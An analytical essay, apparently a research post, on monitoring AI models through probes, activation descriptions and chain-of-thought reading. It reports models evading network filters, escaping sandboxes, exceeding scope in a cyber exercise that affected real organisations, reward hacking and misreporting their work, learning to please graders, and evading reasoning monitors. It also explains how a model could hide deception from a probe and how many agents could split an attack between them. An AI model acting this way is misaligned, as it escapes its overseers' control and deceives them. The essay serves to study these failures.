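These internal signals appeared at the same time as the behaviour, and automated behavioural audits had produced both transcripts. In the first case, anyone who read the command could have seen that it evaded the filter. The internal evidence makes an innocent mistake less likely, which affects how to correct the model. Rewording a rule might help if the model misunderstood it, but would do little if the model already represents its action as a way round the rule.

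More surprisingly, a probe for boredom flagged a coding task in which the completed solution was in the project's history. Nothing prohibited the model from looking at the solution, but after using it, the model presented the result as ordinary engineering work. Nobody had designed the probe to detect reward hacking, so this is a small example of an internal signal leading investigators to something they were not looking for. However, a company that runs many probes on every transcript should expect to find some problems by chance.

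The NLA's descriptions can also be much more alarming than the evidence justifies. During a role play about retraining, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent and wrote that it would not sabotage anything. The tool's descriptions of the same passage included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns against reading this as the model's real position, because the conversation was about resisting retraining and the tool may have picked up that theme. In Anthropic's tests, the model showed no serious resistance of the kind the descriptions suggested.

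The monitoring did affect training, as Anthropic reports that it sometimes addressed problems the system found. This is the clearest practical benefit in these cards, since the company could correct a fault before the model reached users. However, the system found behaviour in training transcripts and did not predict behaviour before it occurred.

### Awareness of graders during training

The same card describes a method that comes closer to early warning. In some coding exercises, a language model graded Mythos 5's work during reinforcement learning, and researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had begun to write for the grader. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, used the NLA to describe the activations at those tokens, and had Claude judge whether the descriptions referred to grading. They distinguished passive awareness that a grader existed from exploitative awareness,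 in which Mythos 5 seemed to consider how the grader would interpret its actions.

Both kinds were more common in exercises that Anthropic had already classed as easy to exploit, and both increased as training went on. The model almost never mentioned the grader in its text. A monitor that searched the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions also recorded a rise, but it flagged far fewer transcripts. Simple probes gave similar results to the NLA. Sparse autoencoders failed to measure the concept, and the researchers suspect that it is too complex for the autoencoders' features or for the way those features are labelled.

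Researchers suppressed Mythos 5's awareness of graders to test whether it affected behaviour. The model then hedged less about minor decisions, drew less attention to its own good conduct and said less often that it had followed instructions. Its reward for such behaviour also fell, which suggests that it had learned these habits because graders rewarded them. The effects were mostly superficial. Awareness of graders was low in transcripts from real use inside the company.

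A monitor that tracks this number during training could alert developers that a model is learning to please its graders before it learns a harmful way to do so. But the researchers studied a version of the model that differed from the final one in important ways, and no such harm followed, so the case cannot show how reliable the warning would be. The company did not change training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness.

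### Measures of test awareness that disagree

Test awareness is harder to measure than the Opus 4.6 experiment suggests. For Mythos 5, researchers took 300 tokens from each audit transcript and scored them in two ways. The NLA score was the share of tokens whose description mentioned a test. The probe score compared the highest reading on each of three directions with readings from real use:

*z* = (highest reading − average in real use) / standard deviation in real use

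The researchers averaged each transcript's three values of *z*. A transcript that was two standard deviations above average on one probe, one above on another and exactly average on the third scored 1. For a third measure, which didn't use activations, they asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test.

All three measures distinguished audits from real use and rose when the scenario was more suspicious, but the correlations between them were small. The probes gave similar scores to real use and to audits based on real coding sessions, while the NLA and the model's own ratings still indicated that many of those audits were tests. Anthropic says the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy. A developer who used only the probes would have been more confident that those audits were realistic than one who used only the NLA.

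The researchers also repeated the suppression experiment at a tenth of the strength used on Opus 4.6. Suppressing one direction, based on descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, reduced mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour. The model became more likely to accept authorisation it could not verify and to bypass approval steps. Suppressing the direction that had the largest effect in Opus 4.6 had no clear effect this time. As a control, the researchers suppressed unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it, and found comparable or smaller effects on misbehaviour. The internal evidence therefore supports the view that test awareness has a modest effect on behaviour, but does not measure that effect precisely.

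Newer models' choices are more often linked to awareness that they are being tested. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the audit transcripts, and a grader scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal readings link awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the new model's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

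According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. This is a fair criticism, because how far anyone should trust the audit depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all audit transcripts, and awareness prevents all misbehaviour in the 43% where it is present. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 57%, where the rate is 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. If the two groups of scenarios are otherwise alike, the overall rate without awareness would also be about 1.8%. They probably aren't alike, since awareness is more common in suspicious scenarios, so the true rate could be a good deal higher. But awareness might also make no difference to most of the choices that matter, in which case 1% would be about right.

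### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can have another model check this text for signs of trouble. Monitoring it takes few resources, people can read it, and it may reveal a plan before the model acts. Activations contain information that never appears in the model's text, but developers need a probe or a verbaliser to interpret them. In the case of the blocked web address, the written reasoning looked harmless, but the NLA's description of the activations did not.

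Reading the text works only as long as the model writes down what matters. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 by instructing it to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without looking suspicious to a monitor. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. It completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 46% when it could plan in private. Access to the reasoning therefore still helped the monitor catch the side task.

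A model could also hide information in its choice of words or punctuation. To check for this, Anthropic took 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from an Opus 4.6 checkpoint and had another model paraphrase them. Anthropic then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the exact wording had carried a hidden code that helped with the mathematics, the copy trained on the paraphrases should have done worse, but the two performed about equally. This is fairly good evidence against a hidden code in mathematical reasoning, but it does not address the simpler problem of a model leaving something out.

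OpenAI reports a similar decline. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's system card states that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of test awareness. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Zvi expects that monitoring written reasoning has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters, though he thinks monitors that also check a model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. His conclusion goes further than these results, because a model that can evade a monitor in some tests may not tend to do so in ordinary work. The results are still a strong reason to have another source of evidence besides written reasoning.

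### Why training on a warning signal can spoil it

A developer with a probe for deception might be tempted to train the model to score low on it:

reward = task score − *c* · probe score

where *c* sets the size of the penalty. The model could earn a higher reward by deceiving less. It could also earn one by representing deception in a way the probe does not detect. If activations had two numbers and the probe read only the first, a model that represented deception as (3, 0) would score 3. Training could move that representation to (0, 3), and the score would fall to zero while the model continued to deceive.

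When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised harmful features during fine-tuning, misalignment similarly returned by another route eventually. Anthropic reports that it never used probe scores as a direct training signal for Mythos 5. It also tries not to reward or penalise models for their written reasoning, because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. For Opus 4.6, a technical error let written reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes.

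Keeping a probe out of the reward does not completely remove the problem. When developers use a probe to find a fault, change the training and check again with the same probe, they still favour models that the probe does not flag. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every transcript, but it could build up over many rounds. Developers could reduce it by reserving some probes for the finished model.

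### Incidents that changed the risk assessment

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how much these checks mattered in practice. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card on 9 June and corrected it on 25 June, changing the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment later in the card (Anthropic, 2026). On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported on a security exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general releases were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

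By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in security tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at low.

The rating therefore changed because of the model's behaviour in the world, after internal checks had already linked at least one broken network rule to a representation of breaking it. Splitting a web address in a sandbox is far less serious than affecting outside organisations, so the June finding did not make the later incidents predictable. It did show that network restrictions would not always stop the model, and that the model could represent what it was doing. Investigators had relevant evidence, but no agreed rule for how much it should raise the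 estimate of risk.

Smaller incidents followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link shorteners to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages, a method similar to splitting an address into fragments. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

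Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly on the basis of experience with earlier models. That experience is reasonable evidence when a new model resembles the earlier ones, but it is least helpful for emergent behaviour, which by definition earlier models did not show.

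Later models did much better on a behavioural test of the same tendency, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The test used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
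|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Better training may well explain most of the fall from 39% to about 3%, but some of it may have come from the models suspecting a test. Mythos 5.2 and its sister version voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. A task that can only be solved by breaking out of a weak sandbox might look like a test. Running the same scenarios again with the representation of being tested suppressed would help separate the two explanations.

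### Behaviour among many agents

Each of these checks examines one model in one transcript at a time, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the unauthorised message board.

The agents' activations would still matter in such a case, since every agent has to read the board and choose its own commands. But the plan may be spread across many agents. One could ask how a server responds, another could test a password, and a third could copy a file that the others had located. Each agent's activations might represent only a small technical task, and a probe for sabotage might correctly find nothing unusual in any agent, because the connection between the tasks would appear only on the board.

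Agents can also influence one another. An agent that would not have started an attack may join one after reading that hundreds of others have joined. Auditors who test a single copy of the model, without showing it such messages, would not see this behaviour.

Pooling signals from many agents could help detect an attack that involves many of them. Suppose ordinary agents' scores on a probe average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and agents in an attack average 0.5. A single score of 0.5 would be weak evidence of an attack, because about 31% of ordinary agents would score higher. If 700 of 1,200 agents took part, the average over all 1,200 would be about 0.29. If the scores were independent, chance would normally move that average by only about 0.03, so the rise would be easy to detect.

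However, the scores may not be independent. The agents could be copies of one model that have all read the same message, so a harmless message about computer security might raise every score at once. Operators would have to monitor many groups at work to learn what normal ones look like, and record the agents' messages to one another to find out what caused a rise in scores.
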